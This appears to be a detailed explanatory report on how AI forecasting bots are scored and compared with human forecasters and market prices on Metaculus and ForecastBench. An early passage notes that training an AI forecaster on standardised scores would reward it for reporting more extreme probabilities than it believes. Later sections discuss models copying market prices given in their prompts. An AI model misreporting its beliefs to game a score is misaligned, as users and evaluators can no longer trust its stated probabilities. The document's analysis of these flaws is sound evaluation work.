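The standardised Brier score divides by the standard deviation of the forecasters' Brier scores on every question, and that standard deviation depends on the outcome. If the other forecasts cluster closely around 10%, the standard deviation is about nine times as large when the event happens as when it doesn't. In a large field, a forecaster who also believes 10% gets its best expected score by forecasting about 1.2%. Adding questions doesn't remove this incentive, because it applies to each one. This hardly matters when researchers standardise forecasts that people made for some other reward, but a developer who trained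 an AI forecaster to do well on standardised scores would be training it to report more extreme probabilities than it believes.

In each case the problem arises because the outcome determines how much an error counts. The weighting of days within a question can cause the same problem. Metaculus normally averages a forecaster's score over the time that a question is open. It gives the example of an employee forecasting whether he will lose his job this year, who sees a 20% chance of it happening this week and a small chance at the end of the year. If the average covered only the days before the question resolved, he could forecast 99% this week and 5% afterwards and get an expected baseline score of +68, compared with +36 for forecasting honestly. Metaculus therefore counts the days after an early resolution as zeros, which makes the expected score higher for honest forecasts (+56) than for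 the exaggerated ones (+48). The bot tournaments avoid the issue by using what Metaculus calls a spot score, which counts only the forecast in place when the question closes.

Prizes change the incentive even when the score is proper. A contestant who wants to finish first may take risks to improve the chance of an exceptional total. Metaculus divides tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each contestant's summed peer score, and contestants with a negative sum get nothing. The *Scores FAQ* calls this method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions.

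The spring 2026 results support that claim for a strong bot. The expected square of a total is the square of its mean plus its variance, so variance brings in some extra prize money. The winning bot averaged 18.9 points on 288 questions, and its confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 32 points per question. If the questions are treated as independent, variance adds about 1% to the expected square, but it would add almost 30% over ten questions. With either number of questions, gambling makes more sense for a bot with an expected total near zero, because a bad result costs it no prize money.

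### How Metaculus compares bots with Pros

The head-to-head score is a peer score with only two contestants:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(P₁ / P₂),

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two gave to the actual outcome. It uses only questions that both answered. For two fixed contestants, the result doesn't depend on who else entered.

Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* set out the method in September 2024, while some of the first season's questions were still unresolved. Committing to a method in advance prevents an organiser from choosing the analysis that gives a preferred result, but this commitment was only partial because Metaculus had already seen results for nearly half of the shared questions.

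An interim leaderboard from that month shows how much the choice of questions can affect a bot's rank. A Metaculus bot running Claude ranked 40th in the bot tournament but first in the head-to-head comparison with the Pros. It had given a 1% chance to "Rockstar" winning a music award, which it did, while the median bot forecast was 62%. The bot lost 383 peer points on that question, but the Pros hadn't answered it, so it didn't count in the head-to-head comparison. Metaculus attributes such differences in rank to noise.

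The first two seasons had only yes/no questions, many of them closely related, such as whether a quantity would exceed each of several thresholds. Metaculus gave each question in a group of N a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), so three related questions count as one and a half, and 64 count as about six. A weighted t-test divides the weighted average score by its standard error, using the sum of the weights in place of the number of questions. This widens the confidence interval for a set with many related questions. The weight formula is a rule of thumb and isn't based on measured correlations.

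Metaculus also tried a bootstrap but kept the t-test because the bootstrap was less conservative. Metaculus had expected the opposite because log scores produce large outliers. For the Claude bot, the bootstrap gave an interval of −8 to 20, and the t-test gave −14 to 28.

The main comparison is between a team of bots and a team of Pros. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans* reports that in the first season the organisers ranked bots on questions the Pros had not answered, then tried the median forecast of the best two, the best three and so on up to ten. The median of the best nine did best. The same procedure picked a single bot the next season, and since early 2025 Metaculus has taken the top ten. According to Wilson and Bash, Metaculus also added numeric and multiple-choice questions that season. The team forecast on a numeric question is the average of its members' probability distributions.

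| Season | Bots in team | Questions shared with Pros | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 9 | 113 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | 1 | 96 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | 10 | 100 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | 10 | 93 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | 10 | 99 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

A negative score means that the Pros did better. For scale, if a perfect forecaster says 50% on a series of coin tosses, an opponent who says 21% or 79% at random would score about −20 against it. An opponent who says 42% or 58% at random would score about −1.25.

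Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* found no clear trend over the first three seasons, and the fourth didn't reveal one either. The intervals for all four overlap, so the bots might have been about 15 points behind throughout. Metaculus suggests that the gap was wider in 2025 because bots handled the new multiple-choice questions badly and because the Pros may have improved. The Pros credit any improvement mainly to practice working as a team. A head-to-head score can't distinguish a weaker bot team from a stronger Pro team.

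### Harder questions at the end of 2024

Between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, the bot team's baseline score on the questions that only bots answered fell from 62 to 29. Metaculus attributes the fall to its deliberate choice to ask more questions with uncertain answers that quarter. The team was also smaller, but that doesn't explain the fall, since the median of the nine best bots would have scored only about 26. A baseline score can fall this much without any loss of forecasting ability, because even a forecaster who knew the exact probabilities would see a similar drop in moving from events with a 7% chance to events with a 20% chance.

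The bot team's head-to-head score against the Pros went from −11.3 to −8.9 over the same period. That change is far too small to count as an improvement, but it is no sign of a collapse either. The Pros faced the same harder questions as the bots, so most of the extra difficulty cancelled out.

### The spring 2026 result

Metaculus drew the shared questions at random from each week's list, subject to some scheduling constraints. The shared set had 63 yes/no, 27 numeric and 9 multiple-choice questions. The Pros had longer to work and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots forecast at the end of the Pros' three days, so they sometimes had slightly fresher news.

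The Pros' lead of 1.25 points per question had a one-sided p-value of 0.247, so if the teams were equally skilled, the Pros would lead by at least this much about a quarter of the time. Metaculus warns against reading this as a tie. The confidence interval runs from a bot lead of more than 2 points to a Pro lead of nearly 5. If scores keep varying as they did this season, it would take about 840 shared questions, more than eight seasons' worth, for a true gap of 1.25 points to equal two standard errors.

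The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bot team scored −2.51 on yes/no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numeric ones. The last two figures deserve little weight because there were so few questions of those types.

The interval is much narrower than in earlier seasons, although the number of questions hardly changed. The intervals imply that the standard deviation of the head-to-head score fell from about 42 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to about 18 in spring 2026. The two teams' forecasts had moved much closer together, which makes their score difference less noisy, as the variance formula in the previous section implies.

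The improvement since the second quarter of 2025 is much better established than the remaining gap. The change of 18.8 points is about four times its standard error. The smaller share of multiple-choice questions can't explain it, since applying the 2025 scores for each question type to the 2026 mix gives −18.7 instead of −20.0. The questions could still have differed in other ways, such as including more that any two competent forecasters would agree on. The Pros still finished ahead in every comparison in Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026*.

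The Pros did better individually than the team result suggests. Metaculus scored each Pro and bot separately on the shared questions and ranked them by total peer score. Nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, and two bots beat the tenth. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten Pros had finished above every bot. Combining forecasts helped the bots in spring 2026. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 in the same analysis. Larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined.

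### Whether choosing the best bots biases the comparison

Metaculus picks the bot team after the season has ended, using only the questions that are not shared, which it likens to a qualifying tournament. It excludes the shared questions because the ten highest scorers on them would include some bots that had merely been lucky, and that luck would count towards the team's result, giving the bots an unfair advantage. A bot that qualifies by luck on the other questions gets no help from it on the shared ones, provided that the two sets are independent.

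The exclusion changed the team in spring 2026. The bots cassi and jonahsingerbot ranked in the top ten across all 297 questions but missed the team, which included laertes and nostreambot instead. On the shared questions, cassi and jonahsingerbot came 14th and 16th in the combined ranking of Pros and bots, while laertes and nostreambot both finished outside the top 20. Choosing the team on all the questions would have added two bots partly because they did well on the questions used for the test.

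Some bias may remain, because the two sets of questions come from the same weeks and can depend on the same events. A correct guess about a court ruling or an oil price could help a bot qualify and then raise its score on a shared question. Metaculus gives related questions in the qualifying set less weight, which reduces this bias but may not eliminate it. Nobody has measured how large the effect is.

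Comparing every bot with the Pros separately would be worse, because if 100 bots were exactly as good as the Pros, two or three would probably appear significantly better at the usual 5% level. Metaculus made such comparisons in the first season as a side analysis, and the Pros beat all 34 bots that had answered enough questions, 31 of them by a significant margin. Choosing the team's size based on its results raises a similar problem. In spring 2026 a team of four bots did best against the Pros, but choosing four for that reason would have meant using the shared questions to select the team after all.

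Even an unbiased selection affects what the result means. Metaculus chose the Pros on their records in earlier tournaments, but chose the bots on their performance during the season itself. Someone who wanted to use a team of bots in January 2026 couldn't have known which ten to pick. The head-to-head score estimates how well the season's best bots forecast as a group, which is probably better than a team picked in January would have done.

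## Scoring a forecaster against the market price

Unlike a peer score, a score against a prediction market's price doesn't depend on which other forecasters enter, because traders set the price whether or not any AI forecaster answers the question. A contract typically pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a forecast of about 60%. ForecastBench also treats the crowd forecasts on Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative as market prices.

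### How ForecastBench uses the price

On ForecastBench's Tournament leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the squared error of its due-date price. If the forecast is f, the price is m and the outcome X is 1 or 0, then

adjusted score = (f − X)² − (m − X)².

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster as accurate as the market averages zero. ForecastBench then adds back the average difficulty of its market questions so that the published figure resembles an ordinary Brier score. Dominus (2026) puts this average at 0.0769 in August 2026, in *The Copier Line*, a forum post that recomputes the leaderboard from its public data and code. An adjusted score of zero therefore corresponded to 72.3 on the Brier Index that month, though this value changes as more questions resolve.

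Suppose the due-date price of a question is 60%, the price shown in the prompt was 50%, and a forecaster says 80%. The table compares this forecaster's adjusted score with those of two copiers.

| | Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 80% | 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12 | 0.64 − 0.36 = +0.28 |
| Copier of the due-date price | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Copier of the shown price | 50% | 0.25 − 0.16 = +0.09 | 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11 |

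The forecaster beats the market on average if the true probability is above 70%, which is halfway between its forecast and the price. Copying the due-date price always scores zero. If the due-date price is exactly right, copying the shown price scores +0.01 on average, a penalty for using old information.

ForecastBench's organisers told Dominus that they use the due-date price because Tournament entries have tools. Models on the Baseline leaderboard don't have tools, so the organisers estimate the difficulty of market questions statistically there. They also subtract the market's squared error in full, so that an entry can rank above the market only by outperforming it. If they subtracted only part of it, an entry could rank higher by answering easier questions.

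The first version of ForecastBench was more favorable to models that copied the market price. According to a ForecastBench (2025) conference presentation, it scored each market question against the crowd's forecast until the question resolved. Until then, a model that repeated the price got a perfect score if the price stayed the same, while a model that had correctly spotted a mistake in the price lost points.

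The current method removes that penalty but doesn't give extra credit for independent work. When everyone answers the same questions, subtracting the market's error changes every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, confirmed this on 25 ForecastBench rounds. In the July 2024 round, the market price had a Brier score of 0.069, better than all 130 model configurations, and 14 of the top 15 configurations had the price in their prompts. Ranking configurations by their score relative to the market therefore put those that copied the price most closely near the top. The paper is an unreviewed preprint from a group that develops forecasting systems.

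### What copying earns

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 was the best model on ForecastBench's market questions, although several newer models had entered. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the price was half a percentage point. They concluded that GPT-4.5 and several other models were simply copying the market prices.

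The correlation is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. According to Dominus, half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0 or 100%, and any competent forecaster would be close to the price on most of those. Some exact matches at 1% or 99% would also occur without copying. Still, agreement this close over 122 questions would be surprising from a model that made its own estimates.

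Copying works because markets are fairly accurate. On 3,175 resolved questions for which Dominus had both prices, the shown price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the due-date price had a score of 0.0767. Copying the shown price would earn about 71 on the Brier Index, compared with 50 for always answering 50%. A one-line program could copy the price without reading the questions, so all of its accuracy would come from the traders.

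The same program would have an adjusted score of +0.0076, slightly worse than the market, because the price it copies is ten days old. That gap is about half the yearly improvement Bastani and colleagues estimated for the best models on market questions. They point out that a copier could do better by looking up the current price before submitting. An entry with web access can therefore reach an adjusted score of about zero by copying, even though Dominus calls that score unreachable.

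An adjusted score near zero doesn't show whether a forecaster copied the market price or independently matched the market's accuracy. Small differences from the price don't settle the question, because a copier can add them with almost no effect on its score. A program that randomly moved every price up or down by three percentage points would raise its expected Brier score by only 0.0009.

### The same models with and without the price

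Running a model on the same questions with and without the price in its prompt measures the price's contribution more directly. ForecastBench does this with its own models. Dominus compared 2,916 matched pairs from 30 runs and found that the price improved the score in 29 runs, by a median of 15.7 Brier Index points. The median score was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price shown would have scored 70.9, so the typical model lowered its score by departing from the price.

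Vaticinus Research made a similar comparison for 17 base models in the July 2024 round. With the price in the prompt, every model's forecasts moved closer to the price and got a better Brier score, with a median improvement of 0.033. Dominus's medians correspond to Brier scores of about 0.235 and 0.102, an improvement four times as large. The two analyses cover different rounds and models, which may explain the difference, but the size of the benefit remains much less certain than its direction.

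These comparisons apply only to ForecastBench's own models, because outside entrants don't publish their prompts or submit a second set of forecasts made without the price. Dominus found that several anonymous entries in the top 30 were within half a point of the market on 41% to 67% of questions. That could reflect copying, a live price lookup, or independent agreement on questions that were nearly settled.

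### Testing 527 entries against the market

Dominus also tested whether any ForecastBench entry had beaten the market by more than luck would explain. The test covered 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each. A bootstrap with 2,000 resamples gave a 95% interval for each entry's average adjusted score.

To allow for so many tests, Dominus applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives to 5% of significant results. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

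The corrected count of 442 is higher than the uncorrected count of 437, even though a correction usually removes findings. This is probably because the uncorrected count used the most extreme 2.5% of outcomes as its threshold, whereas a one-sided version of the correction allows a threshold of about 4% when most entries are clearly worse than the market.

The correction had little chance of identifying a single winner. One exceptional entry among 527 would need a p-value below 0.0001, and the lowest that 2,000 resamples can produce is 0.0005. But more resamples wouldn't have changed the result, because the lowest p-value in favour of any entry was 0.004.

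That p-value belonged to an entry from Cassi, and the superforecasters' median came second:

| | Adjusted score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi, May 2026 entry | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

The superforecasters and Cassi were each better than the market when tested alone. Dominus argues that this is a fair way to read them, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been ForecastBench's human comparison from the start, but less convincing for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute drew attention to Cassi in July 2026 because it had overtaken the superforecasters on the same leaderboard, based on many of the same results. Testing Cassi on those results favours it, just as choosing bots by their performance on the shared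 questions would have favoured them in Metaculus' comparison. Luck alone would produce about two leads this clear among the 90 entries that weren't clearly worse than the market on the uncorrected test, and there were two.

The superforecasters' result is also based on only 57 resolved market questions, and the test treats them as independent. The interval is therefore probably too narrow, and its upper end is already close to zero.

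### Which price the entries failed to beat

Dominus opens the post by saying that 442 entries scored worse than "the price they were handed". The test doesn't show this, because it compares entries with the due-date price, which is a harder standard. An entry that copied the shown price perfectly would be expected to lose by 0.0076, and with enough questions it would test as significantly worse than the market. Dominus also doesn't say that the test left out ForecastBench's runs without a price, so some of the 527 entries may not have been handed one.

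A rougher comparison in the same post uses the shown price. Of 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 scored no better than the estimated score for copying the shown price, and 239 scored no better than the due-date price. Thirty-five entries beat the shown price but not the due-date price. Most entries beat neither, but these counts don't allow for chance, and Dominus doesn't report a significance test against the shown price. The post is one author's unreviewed analysis, although the code is public.

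The choice of price matters for the superforecasters too. On the 57 resolved questions, Dominus gives their median a Brier score of 0.083 and the due-date price 0.100, a lead of 0.017. Vaticinus Research, which appears to use the shown price, gives 0.087 for the superforecasters and 0.131 for the market on 56 questions, a lead of 0.044. The two analyses clearly processed the forecasts somewhat differently, but most of the difference between these leads comes from the market's score. Some of the superforecasters' lead over the shown price probably comes from news they could read in the ten days after that price, rather than from better judgement.

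### A reference made from prices and base rates

Murphy compared forecasting systems with a reference that covers both halves of ForecastBench without using a language model. Its forecast is the market price on market questions and the base rate for the question's source and type on dataset questions. Its Brier Index was 81.5 on market questions, 58.3 on dataset questions and 69.9 overall.

The table shows how far three systems were above or below this reference on the events they shared with it. An asterisk marks a difference significant at the 5% level.

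| System | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLF (Murphy's system) | +2.3 | +4.5* | +3.4* |
| Grok 4.20, October round only | −1.9 | +4.7* | +1.4 |
| Foresight-32B, November round only | −0.6 | −2.3 | −1.5 |

Cassi was also slightly ahead of the reference overall, but not significantly, so BLF was the only system with a significant overall lead. That lead came mainly from dataset questions, where the reference was based only on how often similar events had happened. None of the three systems in the table beat the market price significantly on market questions, even though all of them had it in their prompts.

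This doesn't show that the systems add nothing to the price. In the November round, BLF was 5.1 points ahead of the market, which corresponds to roughly half the market's Brier score, but the lead wasn't statistically significant on 100 questions. The questions were unusually easy for the market. Its score of 81.5 corresponds to a Brier score of 0.034, less than half of what Dominus found across ForecastBench. Murphy chose rounds where many questions had already resolved, and questions that resolve quickly may be closer to settled when forecasters see them.

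As noted earlier, Murphy tested BLF on past questions and didn't adjust for multiple tests, which limits the overall result. Like Dominus's analysis, Murphy's found no clear evidence that an AI system beats the market on market questions.

### Losing to the market while adding information

A forecaster can have information that the market price doesn't reflect and still have a worse Brier score than the market. Suppose the market price is 50% for each of 100 questions, and half of the events happen. A forecaster sorts the questions into two groups of 50. In the first group 70% of the events happen, and in the second 30% do. If it forecasts 70% for the first group and 30% for the second, its Brier score is 0.21, better than the market's 0.25. If it forecasts 95% and 5% for the same groups, its score is 0.27, worse than the market's, even though it sorted the questions just as well.

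Nechepurenko and Shuvalov express this as a formula for the lead over the market:

lead = gain in resolution + gain in reliability.

Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, and reliability measures how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The overconfident forecaster gains 0.04 from resolution but loses 0.0625 from poor reliability, so it finishes 0.0225 behind.

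Combining a forecaster's predictions with the market price can recover information that the price lacks. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, that searches the news and reconciles the forecasts of several agents. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded prediction markets, the system was slightly less accurate than the market, but its forecasts combined with the market's were more accurate than the market alone.

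The average of a forecaster's prediction and the market price can be more accurate than the price alone, even if the forecaster is less accurate than the market. The two have to make different mistakes, so a forecaster that copies the price doesn't help. For example, if the market is typically off by 10 points, the forecaster by 12, and their errors are independent, the average is typically off by about 8.

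Vaticinus Research measured how much forecasts add to the market price across ForecastBench. The method fits two statistical models, one that predicts outcomes from the price alone and one that uses both the price and the forecast. If the second model gets a better log score, the forecast contained information that the price lacked. Adding any second input improves the fit by about 1/(2N) on N questions by chance, so the analysis subtracts that amount.

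Over 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, ForecastBench's own model runs improved the log score by only about 0.001 per question, with no upward trend. In July 2024, superforecasters improved it by about 0.09. On the scale of Metaculus' head-to-head scores, which multiply by 100, these improvements are 0.1 and 9 points.

The gap between the superforecasters and the models is less certain than it looks from these averages. Each superforecaster answered only about 28 questions, and the correction for chance is an approximation that works best with many more. When both groups were scored on the same 56 questions, the gap was 0.087 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.177). The superforecasters could also read ten days of news that the shown price didn't reflect, while most of ForecastBench's own runs had no access to news. Systems from outside teams, many of which can search, averaged 0.004, but almost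 zero without their best round.

### Accuracy and profit

Beating the market's Brier score is different from making money by trading on it. Accuracy depends on how far a forecast is from the truth, while the expected profit on a single contract depends on trading costs and whether the trader picks the right side of the price.

Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and the event's true probability is 62%. A forecaster who says 62% is more accurate than the market but earns only 2 cents per contract on average. A 3-cent fee would turn that into a loss. If the true probability is instead 65%, a forecaster who says 90% is much less accurate than the market, yet earns 5 cents on average before fees by buying one contract.

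The second forecaster could still go broke by betting too much. A common rule for growing money as fast as possible over many bets sets the stake according to the gap between belief and price. With a belief of 90% and a price of 60%, the rule stakes 75% of the trader's money. If the true probability is 65%, repeating such bets shrinks that money by about 20% per bet in the long run. With the correct belief, the rule would stake 12.5% and the money would grow.

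Nechepurenko and Shuvalov avoid these complications by scoring agents' forecasts against the market price instead of having the agents trade.

In Prediction Arena, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, six leading models traded real money for 57 days. Every model lost between 16% and 31% on the prediction market Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. Such a large difference suggests that the returns depended heavily on something besides forecasting skill. FutureSearch also considers profit and loss harder to learn from than forecasting scores.

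The ten-day delay also means that beating the shown price on ForecastBench does not show that a forecaster could have made a profit. The forecaster may have found an error in that price, but nobody can still trade at it when forecasts are due. Even a comparison with the due-date price leaves out fees and the limited amount a trader can buy before the price moves.

### Whether using the price counts as skill

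Someone who wants the best available forecast has no reason to ignore a public price. The superforecasters had prices on all 90 market questions in their set, and Dominus quotes one who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Knowing when to leave a good estimate alone is part of forecasting well. ForecastBench's typical model seems to lack this skill, since it did worse than the price it was given. Banning prices would also defeat the purpose of the Tournament leaderboard, which allows any method.

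Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or merely "aggregate market prices with extra steps". It cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. In explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment argues that a system anchored to prices will overreact when the market does.

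Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, and its main example of them beating the market is weak evidence. It reports that before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064, and one correct forecast can't show that such confidence was justified.

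The objection is stronger when a user's question has no market. A company that wants to know whether its supplier will miss a deadline can't give the model a price, so a score the model earned with prices may greatly overstate how well it will do. Giving models prices can also hide their progress. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year on market questions when they weren't given prices, but by only 0.015 when they were.

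For questions with a market, the useful measure is how much a system improves on the current price. Dominus recommends showing on the leaderboard the score a system would get by copying the market price, which would let readers see this improvement quickly. For other questions, users need results from models that did not see a market price. These results are becoming harder to get because a model with web access can find the market by itself, as Bastani and colleagues point out. ForecastBench's organisers also told Dominus that they plan to retire the price-free Baseline leaderboard.

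## Estimating difficulty when forecasters answer different questions

ForecastBench's dataset questions have no market price to use as a baseline, so their difficulty has to be estimated from the scores of the forecasters who answered them. Those scores also depend on the forecasters' skill, so a question that only weak models attempted will look harder than it was. ForecastBench therefore estimates skill and difficulty together.

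Exam boards face the same problem when pupils sit different versions of a test. *An IRT forecasting model* applies one of their methods, item response theory, to forecasting. The model estimates forecasters' skill and events' difficulty jointly, which puts both on the same scale. ForecastBench uses a simpler method, two-way fixed effects.

### The regression

Two-way fixed effects treats each score as a sum:

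score = forecaster effect + question effect + error.

Lower Brier scores are better, so a low forecaster effect means a good forecaster and a high question effect means a hard question. The error is the part of the score that the two effects don't explain, which could come from a lucky guess, for example.

An analyst fits the regression by choosing the effects that minimize the sum of squared errors. A computer can do this by first setting each question's effect to the average score on that question. It then sets each forecaster's effect to the average amount by which their scores exceed the effects of the questions they answered. Next it subtracts the forecaster effects from the scores, averages the results by question to update the question effects, and keeps updating the two sets of effects in turn until they stop changing.

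The scores can't determine the overall level of the effects, because adding 0.05 to every forecaster effect and subtracting 0.05 from every question effect leaves every predicted score the same. The analyst therefore fixes one effect by convention, for example setting one forecaster's effect to zero. This doesn't change the gaps between forecasters.

The difficulty-adjusted Brier score follows directly:

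adjusted score = Brier score − question effect + average question effect.

As with market questions, adding back the average keeps the result on the Brier scale. A forecaster's average adjusted score equals its forecaster effect plus a constant, so both give the same ranking. The organisers can also calculate adjusted scores for a forecaster they left out of the regression, if other forecasters answered the same questions.

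### An example with three forecasters

Suppose A answered questions 1 and 2, C answered questions 3 and 4, and B answered all four. Setting B's effect to zero gives these results:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Raw average | Forecaster effect | Average adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | – | – | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
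| C | – | – | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.09 |
| Question effect | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.06 | | | |

C's raw average is better than A's by 0.13. But A beat B by 0.04 on both of the questions they shared, while C beat B by only 0.03, so the regression puts A ahead of C by 0.01. C's raw score was low because its questions were easy, and B also did well on them.

A simpler adjustment only subtracts the average score on each question. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which compares AI forecasting systems, does this for multiple-choice questions. For numeric questions, where errors come in different units, it uses the logarithm of the ratio of a system's error to the typical error on that question.

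In the example, subtracting question averages gives A −0.02 and C −0.015. The order is right, but the gap is half the correct size because the averages include A's and C's own scores. This is the first round of the alternating calculation. The second round widens the gap to 0.0075, the third to 0.00875, and further rounds bring it toward 0.01.

Stopping early can also put forecasters in the wrong order. Suppose a weak forecaster D answers questions 3 and 4 and scores 0.20 worse than B on each. D raises the averages on C's questions, so C's score relative to them improves to −0.087, ahead of A's −0.02. The full regression gives D an effect of +0.20 and leaves A ahead of C by 0.01. Metaculus' peer scores can misorder forecasters in the same way as stopping early.

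The regression corrects for forecasters choosing easy questions, but not for their choosing questions they are especially good at. If a bot answers only questions about share prices because it is unusually good at them, its forecaster effect will overstate how well it would do on questions about wars or elections.

### When the linking forecaster changes

Linking means comparing two forecasters through others who answered some of the same questions as each of them. In the example, B is the only link between A and C, so the comparison depends on B being equally skilled on all four questions.

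Suppose questions 3 and 4 came from a later round, and B had got worse by 0.02 in the meantime. An unchanged B would have scored 0.02 and 0.04 on them, so C would have led it by only 0.01. A's true lead over C would then be 0.03, three times the estimate. If B had instead improved by 0.02, an unchanged B would have scored 0.06 and 0.08. C would have led it by 0.05, so C would be better than A by 0.01.

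Any change in B's skill between rounds biases the comparison by the full amount of the change, and adding more questions doesn't remove the bias. The change can't be detected from the four questions either, because a decline in B's skill would affect B's scores in the same way as harder questions in the second round. A second linking forecaster would help if only one of the two had changed, since the gap between their scores would differ from round to round. If both had declined by the same amount, the gap would stay the same and the decline would go undetected.

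Language models can decline together in this way because their training data goes out of date. Metaculus cites Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions generated from news, where performance fell over four years by 21.5% on true/false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice ones. Giving models recent articles reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. The tests used past questions, so later information could have affected the results.

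Using ageing models to link question sets exaggerates progress. As the old models get worse, the regression attributes some of their decline to harder questions and adjusts new models' scores upward for that difficulty.

### Connectedness and long chains

The regression can compare two forecasters only if a path of shared questions connects them. A graph can show whether such a path exists. It has a point for every forecaster and every question, and a line from each forecaster to each question they answered. If the whole graph is connected, the regression can estimate the gap between any two forecasters.

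If B had skipped questions 3 and 4, A and B would form one piece and C another, and each piece would need its own convention. Setting B and C to zero would put A ahead of C by 0.04, while setting A and C to zero would make them equal. Software may still print a ranking, but C's place in it would depend only on the convention.

A connected set of scores can still give a useless comparison. Suppose the only forecaster linking A and C were a program that always answers 50%. It would score 0.25 on every question, so the regression would estimate that all the questions are equally hard and put C ahead by 0.13, the same gap as in the raw averages. A linking forecaster is useful only if it does worse on hard questions than on easy ones.

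When forecasters are connected only through a long chain, chance errors accumulate. If neighbours in the chain share n questions, and the difference between their scores on a question has standard deviation s, the standard error across k links is

s × √(k/n).

With s = 0.15 and n = 200, the standard error is about 0.011 for one link and 0.021 for four. The four-link error is as large as the gap of 0.020 between superforecasters and the best LLM in October 2025. Halving it would take 800 shared questions per link. This formula assumes that the questions are independent and that each link uses separate questions.

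Changes in skill accumulate faster. A chain of four links has three forecasters in the middle, each answering two sets of questions. If each gets worse by 0.005 from the first set to the second, the newest forecaster's advantage over the oldest is overstated by 0.015, about as much as the best models improve in a year. Random changes would partly cancel, but ageing makes all the forecasters worse.

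Using many forecasters as links between the same two rounds reduces the noise. Suppose that m forecasters answered every question in both rounds, with n questions in each. If their errors are independent and have variance σ², the variance of the estimated gap between A and C is

(2σ²/n) × (1 + 1/m).

A direct comparison on n shared questions would have variance 2σ²/n. Using one linking forecaster doubles this variance, but using ten increases it by only 10%. In practice, adding linking forecasters helps less than this, because language models trained on similar data tend to make similar errors. Ten models from one company may reduce the variance little more than two or three independent models would.

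### Three links that disagree

Two systems in Murphy's study show how much the choice of link can matter. Grok 4.20 took part only in the October 2025 round, and Foresight-32B only in the November round. On dataset questions, Grok scored 0.149 and Foresight scored 0.180, both converted from the Brier Index. Murphy's own system BLF, Cassi's system, and the base-rate reference covered both rounds.

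| Link | Link's score in October | Link's score in November | Grok minus link | Foresight minus link | Implied result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLF | 0.141 | 0.136 | +0.008 | +0.044 | Grok ahead by 0.036 |
| Cassi | 0.146 | 0.181 | +0.003 | −0.002 | Foresight ahead by 0.005 |
| Base rates | 0.187 | 0.161 | −0.038 | +0.019 | Grok ahead by 0.057 |

The links conflict even on which round was harder, since Cassi did much worse in November while BLF and the base rates did better. Some of this conflict is probably chance, as each round supplied only 100 dataset questions. Cassi's system may also have changed between rounds, or the November questions may have suited it less. BLF is an imperfect link too, because it didn't forecast live.

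A regression with these three links would average their results and put Grok ahead by about 0.030. On ForecastBench's leaderboard of 20 April 2026, Grok's lead on dataset questions was only about 0.005. The leaderboard's estimate is probably better because it used many more models to estimate the question effects and more questions from each round, but with a gap that small, the true difference could easily be zero.

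### How ForecastBench applies the method

ForecastBench fits the regression for dataset questions on the Tournament leaderboard and for both dataset and market questions on the Baseline leaderboard. For market questions on the Tournament leaderboard, it uses the market price instead.

The two approaches differ in whether a question's difficulty estimate can change after the question resolves. Dominus compared the difficulty estimates that ForecastBench published on five consecutive days in August 2026. None of the 2,987 estimates for market questions changed on the Tournament leaderboard, because the market's squared error is final once a question resolves. All 2,987 changed on the Baseline leaderboard, where new scores alter the forecaster effects, which alter every question effect connected to them. A model's adjusted score can therefore change on a day when none of its questions resolve.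 The same should apply to dataset questions on the Tournament leaderboard, because their difficulty also comes from a regression.

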